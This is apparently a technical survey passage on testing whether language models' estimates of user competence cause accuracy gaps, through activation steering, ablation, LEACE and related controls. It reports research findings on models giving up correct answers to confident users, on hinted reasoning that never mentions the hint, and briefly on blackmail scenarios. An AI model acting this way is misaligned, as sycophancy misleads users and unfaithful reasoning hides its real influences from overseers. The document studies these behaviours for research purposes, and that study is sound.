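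In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced how a hint influences a model's answer as it reasons. They took 40 exam questions on which a hint had misled a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and for each one picked reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint and had the model finish it 100 times, then repeated this, adding one more sentence each time. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single decisive sentence. The word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. A model's estimate that the user is a novice might shift its answers in the same gradual way, and reading its reasoning for remarks about the user wouldn't reveal this.

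If copied reasoning ends by stating an answer, the model may simply repeat that answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) separates the influence of the reasoning steps from that of the stated answer by pairing correct and corrupted steps with correct and wrong final lines, on 300 school mathematics problems per combination. It presents the experiment as evidence that the stated answer influences the model more than the steps do. A researcher who holds reasoning fixed should cut the final line that states the answer, or the edit may appear to have no effect.

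The model should also write the text itself. In scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail, Macar and colleagues found that inserting handwritten sentences into its reasoning had little effect on its decision. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had a much larger effect. Rewriting a model's reasoning by hand to sound as if it were meant for a novice would therefore be a poor substitute for editing the estimate and letting the model write the reasoning.

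## Steering the estimate while the prompt stays fixed

A direction that separates novices from experts may still have no influence on a model's answers. To test for an influence, a researcher can push the activations along that direction while the model reads an unchanged prompt:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and token position, v is the competence direction scaled to length one, and α is the size of the push. A positive α moves the activations towards "expert" and a negative one towards "novice". Since the text is the same in both runs, any systematic difference in accuracy must come from the push, but the push may affect accuracy through something other than the competence estimate.

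### Where to push, and how hard

The push has to come after the layers that combine the cues and before the layers that determine the answer, so a middle layer is the usual choice. Pushing at several layers has a larger effect than the size of each push suggests, because the residual stream carries every push forward. Chen and colleagues pushed at ten consecutive layers when they tested their control probes. Ten pushes of size 3 add up to 30 by the last layer, unless the layers in between counteract them.

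The result can depend on which tokens are steered. *Don't Ask* (2026) examines the numerical ratings that language models give themselves. In a small Llama model, steering only the conversation before the rating question moved the probe's score on the model's reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations, but with one exception the rating barely changed. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the effect of steering every token. A researcher who steered only the tokens of a biography could therefore change the competence estimate a lot, see no change in accuracy and wrongly conclude that the estimate has no effect. Steering from the first token of the question to the end of the answer is safer.

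As for strength, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning, in which too small a push does nothing and too large a one degrades the model's performance. A mediation test has a natural unit, the difference that real cues produce:

1. Compute v · h for matched novice and expert prompts at the chosen layer and tokens. Suppose the averages are 2 and 5.
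2. Push the expert prompts by α = −3 and the novice prompts by α = +3.
3. Check with a probe at a later layer that the pushed expert prompts now score like real novice prompts.
4. Repeat with pushes of half, twice and four times that size, in both directions.
5. Repeat everything with control directions of the same length.

### Reading the dose-response curve

Step 4 gives a dose-response curve, which helps distinguish an effect of the estimate from damage to the model. The accuracies below are invented. The pushes are in multiples of the natural difference, and negative values push towards "novice".

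| Pattern | −4 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate affects accuracy | 68% | 77% | 80% | 82% | 86% |
| The push damages the model | 62% | 79% | 80% | 79% | 63% |
| The effect appears only outside the natural range | 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 84% |

Real curves will usually mix these patterns. If A(α) is the accuracy after a push of size α, two quantities separate the mixture roughly:

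directional part = [A(α) − A(−α)] / 2

common part = [A(α) + A(−α)] / 2 − A(0)

In the second row at a push of 4, the directional part is half a point and the common part is −17.5 points, so nearly all of the loss occurs whichever way the researcher pushes. This usually indicates damage. It could also mean that the model answers best when the estimate agrees with the prompt, so that a push in either direction lowers accuracy.

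The design of *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) would suit a test of the accuracy gap, although the paper steers along a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, not novices from experts. It fits this direction on 200 TruthfulQA questions and steers on the other 617, at 20 strengths from −5 to 5, where one unit is 5% of the average length of an activation vector. In Qwen2-7B, steering along a random direction lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and steering at right angles to the learned direction lowered it by 0.3 points. Neither change was significant.

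One random direction is not enough to show that a competence direction is special. If the researcher tries 19 random directions and the competence direction has a larger effect than all of them, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 20. But even this is a low bar, because random directions tend to do very little. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, including a difference-in-means direction, and added a control that makes the same calculation with shuffled labels. In the smaller of two Gemma-2 models, steering along the real directions lowered the relevance of answers by 0.27 and their fluency by 0.26 on scales from 0 to 2. The shuffled version lowered them by 0.01 and 0.004. (A researcher who copies this control should rescale the shuffled direction, since shuffling the labels makes the two averages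 almost equal and the difference between them short.)

Directions for unrelated attributes are therefore a stricter control. Yang and colleagues steered towards 500 concepts, and weak steering towards some of them raised the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU. Steering the opposite way removed the gain or turned it into a loss. So a concept with no obvious connection to the user can also affect exam accuracy in a way that depends on the direction of steering. If steering towards "the user likes gardening" changes accuracy as much as steering towards "the user is a novice", the change is probably not due to the model's estimate of competence.

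The researcher also needs some simple questions, such as copying a word or choosing the larger of two numbers, and should first check that the model answers them equally accurately under ordinary novice and expert prompts. If steering then lowers accuracy on these questions too, it has an effect that the cues in ordinary prompts do not.

### A Llama 2 model under challenge

The LessWrong forum post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* describes the experiment closest to a steering test of accuracy. The experiment used Llama-2-13b-chat, the 2023 model in which Chen and colleagues had found the education directions. Each of 1,000 conversations contained a grade-school mathematics problem, a correct answer from the model and a confident objection from the user, who proposed a wrong number without giving a reason. The experimenter pushed the model's activations by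 the same amount towards "educated", towards "uneducated" or in a random direction, and counted how often the model adopted the user's number. A follow-up swapped the two numbers, so that the model's first answer was wrong and the user's correction was right.

| Push | User wrong: model adopts the wrong answer | User right: model accepts the correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% |
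| Towards "uneducated" | 39% | 64% |
| Random direction | No change | 85% |

When the user was wrong, steering the model towards a high estimate of the user's competence lowered accuracy, which is the reverse of the accuracy gap. Assuming the model kept its correct answer whenever it didn't adopt the user's, 38% of its final answers were right without steering, 3% when steered towards "educated" and 61% when steered towards "uneducated".

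Steering changes how often the model gives way to the user, so its effect on accuracy reversed when the user was right. Steering towards "uneducated" made the model give way 23 points less often to wrong users and 22 points less often to right ones, so it hardly affected how well the model distinguished between them. After steering towards "educated", the model barely distinguished between them. It gave way to right users only 2.5 points more often than to wrong ones, compared with 24 points more often without steering.

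Whether a high estimate helps or hurts here thus depends on how often users are right when they object. Let p be that share. The accuracy of the final answers is then

educated: 3(1 − p) + 99.5p

uneducated: 61(1 − p) + 64p

The model is equally accurate under both steering directions when 62% of objections are right (p = 0.62). It is more accurate when steered towards "uneducated" if the share is lower, and towards "educated" if it is higher.

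A commenter argued that an assistant is sensible to defer more readily to someone who knows the subject. The experimenter replied that the user offers no argument and that Llama's replies were shortest in the condition where it conceded most often, which suggests that it wasn't rechecking the arithmetic. Short replies are weak evidence, since agreeing takes fewer words than defending an answer. The conversations also supplied Llama's first answer, so it may not have been able to solve every problem by itself.

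This is still the best available evidence that a direction for the user's education can change whether an answer is right. The effect is very large and reverses when the push is reversed, and a push along a random direction had no such effect. But the experiment, reported in a forum post, tested only one old model on one task, and the random push was its only control. None of its four conditions used conversations in which the user's own words suggest more or less schooling, so it can't show whether real cues move the estimate far enough to affect accuracy.

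A newer experiment shows that a model's tendency to give in when challenged can be steered without any reference to who the user is. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) computed the average difference between a model's activations when it kept a right answer under challenge and when it abandoned one. Using this difference to steer Qwen3-4B towards keeping its answers cut the rate at which it abandoned right ones from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the rate at which it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. Steering only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Llama's "educated" direction may overlap with a direction like this one, in which case deference would be a separate variable to rule out.

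The accuracy gap concerns the model's first answers, before anyone has objected. Applying the same steering on the same 1,000 problems without challenging its answers would be a more direct test and would take little compute.

### An expertise vector in three models

Keren Fuentes and Aaron Mueller's *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* is the most thorough steering study of a competence estimate, though it measures reading level and hiring decisions rather than accuracy. They wrote sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens, and took the difference in means, which they call e. They then added αe to the activations at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

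In the first task, the models answered questions written by GPT-5, 100 for each of 20 occupations. Fuentes and Mueller scored the answers with the average of two readability formulas, which use measures such as syllables per word and unfamiliar vocabulary. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, pushing towards "expert" raised the reading level and pushing towards "novice" lowered it, by amounts that varied between occupations. The content also changed in one printed example, where a developer asked what to put in a first pull request (a proposed change to shared code). After a novice push, the answer began by explaining what a pull request is, which the unsteered answer did not do.

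In the second task, the models read 111 résumés for an IT job and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether they would hire the candidate. The names on the résumés signalled race and gender. Besides e, Fuentes and Mueller tested a vector specific to hiring, made from the difference between relevant and irrelevant résumés. The table gives the percentage of candidates hired.

| Model and vector | Towards "expert" | Unsteered | Towards "novice" |
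|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, e | 74.6 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, hiring vector | 50.7 | 48.9 | 39.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, e | 78.4 | 78.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, hiring vector | 81.1 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, e | 98.9 | 95.3 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, hiring vector | 100.0 | 95.3 | 2.7 |

The result for Gemma-2-2B is almost perfectly symmetrical, with a directional part of 24.9 points and a common part of 0.1, a pattern that general damage doesn't produce. In Gemma-2-9B, the push towards "expert" had no effect. Fuentes and Mueller list settings for this model that make the novice push twice as large as the expert one, so the two columns may not be comparable. The hiring vector's effects are less informative, because Fuentes and Mueller chose its layer and token position to favour "Yes" over "No" as strongly as possible, using 20 prompts from the same set of résumés.

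The paper reports no random-direction control, but it tests vectors for other good qualities in a worker. In Llama-3-8B, steering towards "collaboration" raised the hiring rate from 95.3% to 100%, and steering away from it lowered the rate to 85.4%. For "adaptability", the rates were 100% and 88.5%. Most of these vectors point in directions similar to e, so part of e's effect on hiring may come from a general favourable impression of the candidate. However, steering towards novice along e had a much larger effect than steering away from either of these two qualities.

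Fuentes and Mueller also ran a test without steering, in which they appended a short user description to each question, such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and projected the activations at its last token onto e. The resulting expertise score was higher for adults than for children in all three models, and higher for college graduates than for people who never attended college in all but Gemma-2-2B. It also varied with race, gender and income, which are not evidence of whether someone knows a subject. In Gemma-2-2B, for instance, it was higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian ones. Yet the reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender, though low-income users generally got simpler answers.

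The demographic evidence for hiring is weaker than the main text suggests. Hiring rates didn't differ significantly by race or gender in any model, but Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the internal signals still did. In their appendix, however, they report no significant demographic differences in the expertise scores for this task either. The average scores are very close, ranging in Gemma-2-9B, for example, from 67.01 to 67.28 along e.

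### Whether the vector mediates

Fuentes and Mueller write that their vectors "causally mediate" the models' behaviour. Steering tests only whether the estimate affects the output, while the expertise scores test whether the cue affects the estimate. A study can find both effects and still not show that the cue changes the output through the estimate, because the cue may shift the estimate too little to matter.

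This worry is practical because the push is strong. Since e is the full average difference between the expert and novice sentences, α = 5 adds five times that difference. Fuentes and Mueller chose 5 and −5 for most experiments, and −10 for the novice push in Gemma-2-9B, after comparing the change in reading level with the rise in perplexity. If a real biography moves the estimate by only a tenth of e, the effect of such a push is weak evidence about the effect of the biography.

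Several of their own results suggest that natural movements along e don't control the output. Race and gender moved the expertise score but barely changed the reading level. In Gemma-2-9B, low-income users had high expertise scores, which should have led to more complex answers, but they received simpler ones. And in Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on expertise than accepted ones, even though pushing towards "novice" cut hiring by more than half. Something other than the position along e must have decided most of these cases without steering.

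None of this rules out mediation for education, where the expertise score and the reading level mostly moved together. Instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat model, widened the gap in reading level between answers to more and less educated users, which suggests that models learn at that stage to adapt their answers to the user's expertise. But the score and the reading level could also move together because the biography affects each of them separately.

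*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) states as a general rule that steering an activation through a series of targets changes the output only if the activation mediates the effect of the input. This is reasonable when some real input produces each target value. It doesn't carry over to a push several times longer than any natural difference between activations, because the model has never processed such a vector and its response is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary prompts.

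Even a push of natural size can produce an unnatural vector if the real activations lie along a curve, because a straight line between two points on a curve leaves it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared steering in a straight line with steering along the curve, using a model that predicted numbers from a distribution whose average the researchers varied. Straight-line steering gave predictions far from any distribution of the right width, while steering along the curve of real activations kept them much closer. For competence, the researcher could check whether the activations for users of intermediate education fall on the line between those for novices and experts. If they don't, the researcher could steer through these intermediate activations instead of straight from one end to the other.

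### What else a push changes

Strong steering damages a model's answers, often by more than the accuracy gap being measured. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength increased, the intended behaviour grew stronger and then weaker, while the coherence and relevance of the answers fell throughout. On a scale of 0 to 100, relevance averaged 44.0 with steering and about 80 when a prompt asked for the same behaviour. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. These averages pool all the trials, so weak steering probably did less harm. The distance between the positive and negative examples didn't predict how well steering worked (the correlation was −0.045), so steering along a probe's direction may not work even if the probe separates novices from experts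 very clearly.

The accuracy lost to steering depends heavily on the method. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three methods of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by about 16, 13 and 3 points. The 16-point loss was so large because ordinary text scored below that method's honesty threshold, so the method steered too strongly even on harmless exam questions. In a separate test of steering for compassion, high strengths of the method behind the 13-point loss reduced accuracy to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Even the 3-point loss is as large as a typical accuracy gap, and it occurred on questions that had nothing to do with honesty.

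*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activation vector instead of adding to it. This largely preserved accuracy on a set of small benchmarks and sometimes improved it, though accuracy dropped at some angles, mainly in smaller models. Some of the changes in accuracy came from the format of the answers, which is another reason to count unusable answers separately from wrong ones.

Yang and colleagues tested for side effects more broadly, with eleven measures that included MMLU, TruthfulQA and a mathematics test. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intended effect. On both of their models, any steering method that had a stronger effect than an ordinary written instruction also caused more side effects. This favours prompts as a way to control a model's behaviour. Researchers running a mediation test have to keep the prompt fixed, but they can usually avoid the strong steering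 that causes most of the side effects.

Even weak steering may change more than the model's estimate of the user's competence. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and found that steering rarely changed only the intended behaviour. It also found that activations from unsteered text can be used to predict whether a side effect will strengthen or weaken another behaviour. A researcher could use this to check in advance whether a competence direction is likely to affect behaviours such as refusing requests or agreeing with the user.

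Style is the side effect most likely to mislead here. The difference between expert and novice prompts may contain both "this user knows little" and "write simply", in which case steering changes both. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) scored steered answers on features such as reasoning depth, use of evidence and emotional tone, and printed examples of each changing. If steering towards "novice" makes a model skip reasoning steps, accuracy may fall because the answer is shorter, regardless of what the model encodes about the user. A language model that grades free text may also mark a plain answer as incomplete.

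Multiple-choice questions with a one-letter answer leave almost no room for differences in style. If a push of natural size lowers accuracy on these questions as well as in free text, neither simpler writing nor a biased grader can fully explain the loss. If it lowers accuracy only in free text, the researcher should compare the length and reasoning of the answers before attributing the loss to the competence estimate. The researcher could also remove the "write simply" component from v and steer again, but this would understate the effect if writing simply is part of how the estimate lowers accuracy in ordinary use, as it may be.

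## Removing the estimate and remeasuring the gap

Ablation gives every user the same competence estimate, and remeasuring then shows whether the accuracy gap between users closes. This comes closer to showing whether the estimate lowers accuracy in ordinary use, which steering can't show.

The simplest method subtracts the activations' whole component along the competence direction v, which has length one:

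h′ = h − (v · h)v

The test has four steps:

1. Measure accuracy on the same questions with novice cues and with expert cues.
2. Remove the component from both sets of prompts, at every token of the chosen layers.
3. Measure both accuracies again.
4. Compare the gap before and after, then repeat everything with random directions.

### Why both conditions need the edit

These invented results show why the size of the gap is not enough by itself:

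| Result of the removal | Expert cues | Novice cues | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| Novices recover | 80% | 79% | 1 point |
| Experts get worse | 75% | 74% | 1 point |
| Everyone improves | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| The model guesses on half the questions | 52.5% | 49.5% | 3 points |

The gap can shrink to 1 point because accuracy rises for novices or because it falls for experts. Only a rise for novices means that the model's estimate of their competence had been lowering its accuracy. If accuracy falls for experts, the edit may have made the model estimate that every user is a novice, or it may have damaged something the model needed only for the expert prompts.

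When an edit raises accuracy equally for everyone, the gap doesn't change. A researcher who edited only the novice prompts would compare the new 77% for novices with the old 80% and wrongly conclude that half the gap had closed. In the last row, the edit makes the model guess among four options on half the questions for all users. Guessing is equally accurate for everyone, so this halves the gap even if the edit leaves the competence estimate intact.

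### What to put in place of the estimate

Subtracting the whole component sets it to zero, which is not necessarily a neutral value. In the steering example, novices averaged 2 along the competence direction and experts averaged 5. Zero is then further from the experts than a real novice is, so the edit would make every user look like an extreme novice. A safer version moves everyone to a chosen value b, such as the midpoint, 3.5:

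h′ = h − (v · h − b)v

Any gap that remains is the controlled direct effect at b. Some choices of b can stop the model from working. In early tests for *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that setting race and gender components to zero left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so they used the midpoint instead.

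Both versions edit along a single direction, and other directions may still carry information about competence. *Iterative projection* addresses this by training a probe, removing its direction, and training a new probe on what is left, until no probe does better than always guessing the more common label.

Repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction can remove far more than competence. In the earlier example, the residual stream holds two numbers, c + t and t, where c is the user's competence and t is how technical the topic is. Suppose c and t are uncorrelated and both average zero. The best probe for c uses the direction (1, −1), and removing it leaves t + c/2 in both places. Both values still depend on c, so a second probe finds the direction (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves two zeros, so the information about the topic is lost too.

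Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out how little an edit has to change. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average activation. (They measure this by the loss functions used to train such classifiers.) Their method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. For two groups, the formula reduces to

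h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here δ is the experts' average activation minus the novices', μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance of the activations. The fraction measures competence along a direction that corrects for other variables, as a good probe does. The subtraction is along δ, which tends to be the better direction for editing.

| Method | What remains of (c + t, t) |
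|---|---|
| Removing the difference in means | (0, t) |
| Removing the best probe's direction | (t + c/2, t + c/2) |
| Iterative projection, two rounds | (0, 0) |
| LEACE | (t, t) |

Only LEACE removes the estimate of user competence and nothing else. Belrose and colleagues removed information about each word's part of speech from BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, whereas twenty rounds of iterative projection deleted 360 and still left some of the information readable.

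They also removed information about part of speech from the input to every layer of several larger models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no effect. A cruder erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlations raised the error to 3.24, so a researcher who used only that method would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

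LEACE needs a good estimate of the covariance matrix Σ, which has about 8 million distinct entries for Llama 3-8B. Belrose and colleagues used about 4 million tokens of text for their estimates. With a few hundred prompts and one vector from each, the estimated Σ has no inverse, and the eraser may fit chance patterns in those prompts and fail to remove competence from the model's activations on new ones.

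### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can read, by removing that information. They removed a grammatical property from BERT's last layer by iterative projection and checked whether the model could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, no edit | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
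|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, the removal lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. So a property can be easy to read from a layer but have almost no effect on the model's predictions. The last row shows a danger of iterative projection, which deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors. Deleting that many ruins the model whichever ones they are.

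A further control tests whether the edit removed more than the property. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model and retrained the next layer. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the edit must have destroyed other information in that case. A researcher could run a similar test for competence without retraining, by setting each expert prompt's value along v to the experts' average and each novice prompt's value to the novices' average. If the original accuracies don't return, the edit has removed something besides the difference between the groups.

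### Removing race, gender and age from film recommendations

Nobody seems to have removed a competence estimate and remeasured accuracy. Yan, Wu and Le's *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* has a similar design, but the estimates are of race, gender and age instead of competence, and the outputs are film recommendations instead of exam answers.

Yan, Wu and Le used GPT-4o to write conversations with five user turns. Each turn contained one cue to the user's identity, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference, but never named the identity. Each conversation had a matched neutral version, and both versions ended by asking for five films. The researchers made 50 pairs for each of nine identities and ran them on five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

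They measured the effect of the cues by the distance in meaning between the plot summaries of the films recommended with and without cues, and by the share of the five films that GPT-4o tagged as associated with the identity. To find the layers responsible, they patched the last token's activation from the cued run into the neutral run, one layer at a time. They then ranked the layers by how far each patch moved the next-token probabilities towards those of the cued run.

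At the ten highest-ranked layers, the size of the difference between cued and neutral activations correlated with the change in recommendations. The highest correlation was 0.87, for Asian cues in Llama-3-8B. For White cues, which didn't significantly change any model's recommendations, the correlation with distance in meaning never exceeded 0.34. As with Fuentes and Mueller's expertise scores, such a correlation could arise without mediation.

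The removal experiments used the three smaller models and conversations with cues to two attributes at once, such as race and age. For each attribute, the direction v was the average difference between cued and neutral activations, after subtracting the part it shared with the other attribute. The edit was

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

with strengths α from 0.5 to 5. At strength 5, removing the race direction from Qwen3-8B lowered the share of race-tagged films by 0.128 when the conversation also had age cues, which is about two thirds of a film in a list of five.

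But strength 5 doesn't remove the signal. If c is the activation's component along v, the edit leaves

c − αc = (1 − α)c

At α = 1 the remaining component is zero. At α = 2 it is −c, and at α = 5 it is −4c, which is four times the original size with the sign reversed. In the steering example, a strength of 5 would move novices from 2 to −8 and experts from 5 to −20, so the difference between the groups would reverse and grow from 3 to 12. The headline results therefore come from strongly reversing the signal, which is closer to steering than to ablation.

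Yan, Wu and Le also report every result at exact removal. The share of tagged films fell significantly in 7 of 18 settings when they chose the best strength for each:

| Model and attribute removed | Other attribute in the conversation | Best strength | Change at best strength | Change at exact removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, gender | Race | 5 | −0.169 | −0.009 |
| Qwen3-8B, race | Age | 4 | −0.130 | −0.059 |
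| Qwen3-8B, race | Gender | 5 | −0.092 | −0.019 |
| Mistral-7B, gender | Age | 5 | −0.039 | −0.005 |
| Qwen3-8B, gender | Age | 5 | −0.030 | +0.018 |
| Llama-3-8B, race | Gender | 2 | −0.030 | −0.017 |
| Mistral-7B, age | Gender | 5 | −0.024 | −0.011 |

At exact removal, only three of these seven changes are significant: the two for race in Qwen3-8B and the one for age in Mistral-7B. The largest effect in the study almost disappears. The shift in the distance in meaning is more robust, and is significant and in the predicted direction in 11 of the 18 settings.

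Whether removal works better than prompting also depends on the model and the measure. Yan, Wu and Le report that removal was up to 9.2 times as effective as telling Qwen3-8B to ignore demographics. That ratio is for distance in meaning at strength 5, and it is so high because the prompt had almost no effect there (0.006, compared with 0.055 for removal). For race-tagged films in Qwen3-8B, exact removal did slightly better than the prompt in conversations with age cues (−0.059 against −0.049) and worse in those with gender cues (−0.019 against −0.044). In Llama-3-8B, the prompt lowered the share of gender- and age-tagged films by 0.054 to 0.076, whereas removal didn't lower it at any strength.

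Removal was also supposed to leave the other attribute unaffected, and it did in three of the seven settings: both gender removals in Mistral-7B and the race removal in Llama-3-8B. None of these three effects is significant at exact removal. In Qwen3-8B, removing race in conversations with age cues lowered age-tagged films by 0.104, nearly as much as race-tagged ones, and removing gender lowered age-tagged films by 0.128, four times as much as gender-tagged ones. A competence direction could easily overlap with age or nationality similarly.

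The choice of direction also limits the study as a model for testing the accuracy gap. Since v is the average of everything the cues changed, it includes the topics they brought up as well as any estimate of who the user is. Removing it could suppress the recommendations even if the model had only been continuing a conversation about a Kwanzaa celebration, for example. Yan, Wu and Le acknowledge that their design doesn't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of an estimate, which correspond to the direct and mediated paths.

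### The cost in accuracy

To check for general damage, Yan, Wu and Le gave each model 500 MMLU questions with the edit on. The largest loss was 2.8 points at strength 5 and 0.6 points at exact removal, both in Qwen3-8B. Either loss is tolerable for film recommendations, but 2.8 points is as large as the accuracy gap this test would measure. In the matched American biographies, low education lowered Claude 3 Opus's SciQ accuracy by 2.4 points.

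Even the smaller loss, 3 questions out of 500, is uncertain. If 5% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, the 95% interval extends about 2 percentage points each way. A loss that affects novices and experts equally doesn't change the gap between them, but MMLU questions without any cues about the user's competence can't show whether the loss is equal.

Formatting had a larger effect than any of the edits. The instruction to ignore demographics raised Qwen3-8B's MMLU accuracy from 63.4% to 73.4%, with gains even in mathematics. Yan, Wu and Le attribute this to the system prompt changing the input format. If a low-competence cue went in the system prompt and the control had no system prompt, a difference like this could hide the whole accuracy gap or be mistaken for it.

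### Race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks removed the representations of race and gender, at full strength, from models screening résumés. Before the removal, the models showed little bias in simple tests, but adding details such as the company's name and culture produced differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

The researchers computed the difference in mean activations between groups from a separate set of synthetic scenarios and scaled it by how much each entry of the vector varies. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along this direction, at every layer and token. Across four open-weight models, the bias usually fell below 1 point and always fell below 2.5. A model that rejected everyone would also show no bias, so they checked acceptance rates too. In settings where the models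 had not been biased, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

The edit also worked when only a college affiliation suggested the candidate's race. Its directions came from scenarios that signalled race in other ways, mainly by name, yet it still reduced the preference for candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks point out that colleges differ in more than race, but an edit fitted to one kind of cue is unlikely to work on another unless the model represents the two similarly. The equivalent for competence would be to fit the eraser on biographies and test it on misspelled questions without biographies. If accuracy on those questions rose, deleting the words of a biography couldn't explain the increase.

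MMLU accuracy fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. Gemma-3 12B would be a poor choice for testing a 3-point gap because its accuracy fell by more than that.

Karvonen and Marks eliminated most of the bias without reversing any signal, but exact removal did much less in Yan, Wu and Le's experiment. The two experiments used different models, tasks and directions, so there is no single explanation. One plausible reason is that Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, while Yan, Wu and Le edited only two to six.

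### Readable before it affects the answer

The layer where competence is easiest to predict with a probe may be the wrong one to edit. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-2.5-3B questions such as which continent Kenya is in. They took the difference between the activations for two countries, such as Kenya and China, and subtracted the parts that encoded the continent. This left a direction that represented which country the question was about.

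They then made two edits at the end of the question, one layer at a time. *Deletion* moved the activation to the midpoint between the two countries, and *reversal* moved it to the other country's side. These edits are equivalent to strengths 1 and 2, respectively, measured from the midpoint. Each edit had eight random controls of the same length.

The requested country was readable in early layers, but editing the direction there had no detectable effect on the answer. Edits began to change the answer and the model's later encoding of the continent only after the direction had grown stronger over later layers. In a related experiment with two countries in each question, Llama showed no sustained range of layers where these edits had an effect, so the pattern may not hold for every model.

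If competence behaves in this way, a researcher who picks the layer with the most accurate probe could remove the estimate before any later layer uses it. They could then find no change in the gap and wrongly conclude that the estimate doesn't contribute to it. It's better to try removing the estimate at several depths on a separate set of questions, and also to remove it at every layer.

Wei and colleagues also found that some of their edits were so small that they rounded to zero in the 16-bit arithmetic models commonly run in. They switched to 32-bit numbers and checked the vector that the program had actually written. Without that check, a failed edit would look like evidence that the estimate has no effect.

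### When the gap stays open

A gap that survives removal is evidence for the wording explanation only if the estimate has really gone. Copies can survive in several ways.

A copy of the estimate may be nonlinear. Suppose that along some axis every expert has the value 0, while 90% of novices have +1 and 10% have −9. Both groups average zero, so LEACE changes nothing and a logistic probe gains nothing from this axis. Yet a novice's value is higher than an expert's 90% of the time, and a later layer could easily use that difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when the groups have equal averages. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone who lacks detailed knowledge of how the data arose can remove every nonlinear trace without damaging the activations.

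The averages may also be equal overall but not within each subject, because a difference between novices and experts on physics questions could cancel an opposite one on history questions. This may have happened when Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's encodings of short biographies and used the edited encodings to predict professions. The difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose again to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited encodings. Their eraser equalised the average encodings of men and women across all professions, which doesn't equalise them within nursing or surgery.

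Other copies of the estimate may remain at token positions or layers that the edit didn't reach. The words "I left school at fourteen" are still in the prompt, and any later layer can attend to them and compute the estimate again. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase at every layer in sequence. They fit an eraser at one layer, apply it, run the edited activations through to the next layer and fit a new eraser there. Fitting all the erasers on unedited runs can fail, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

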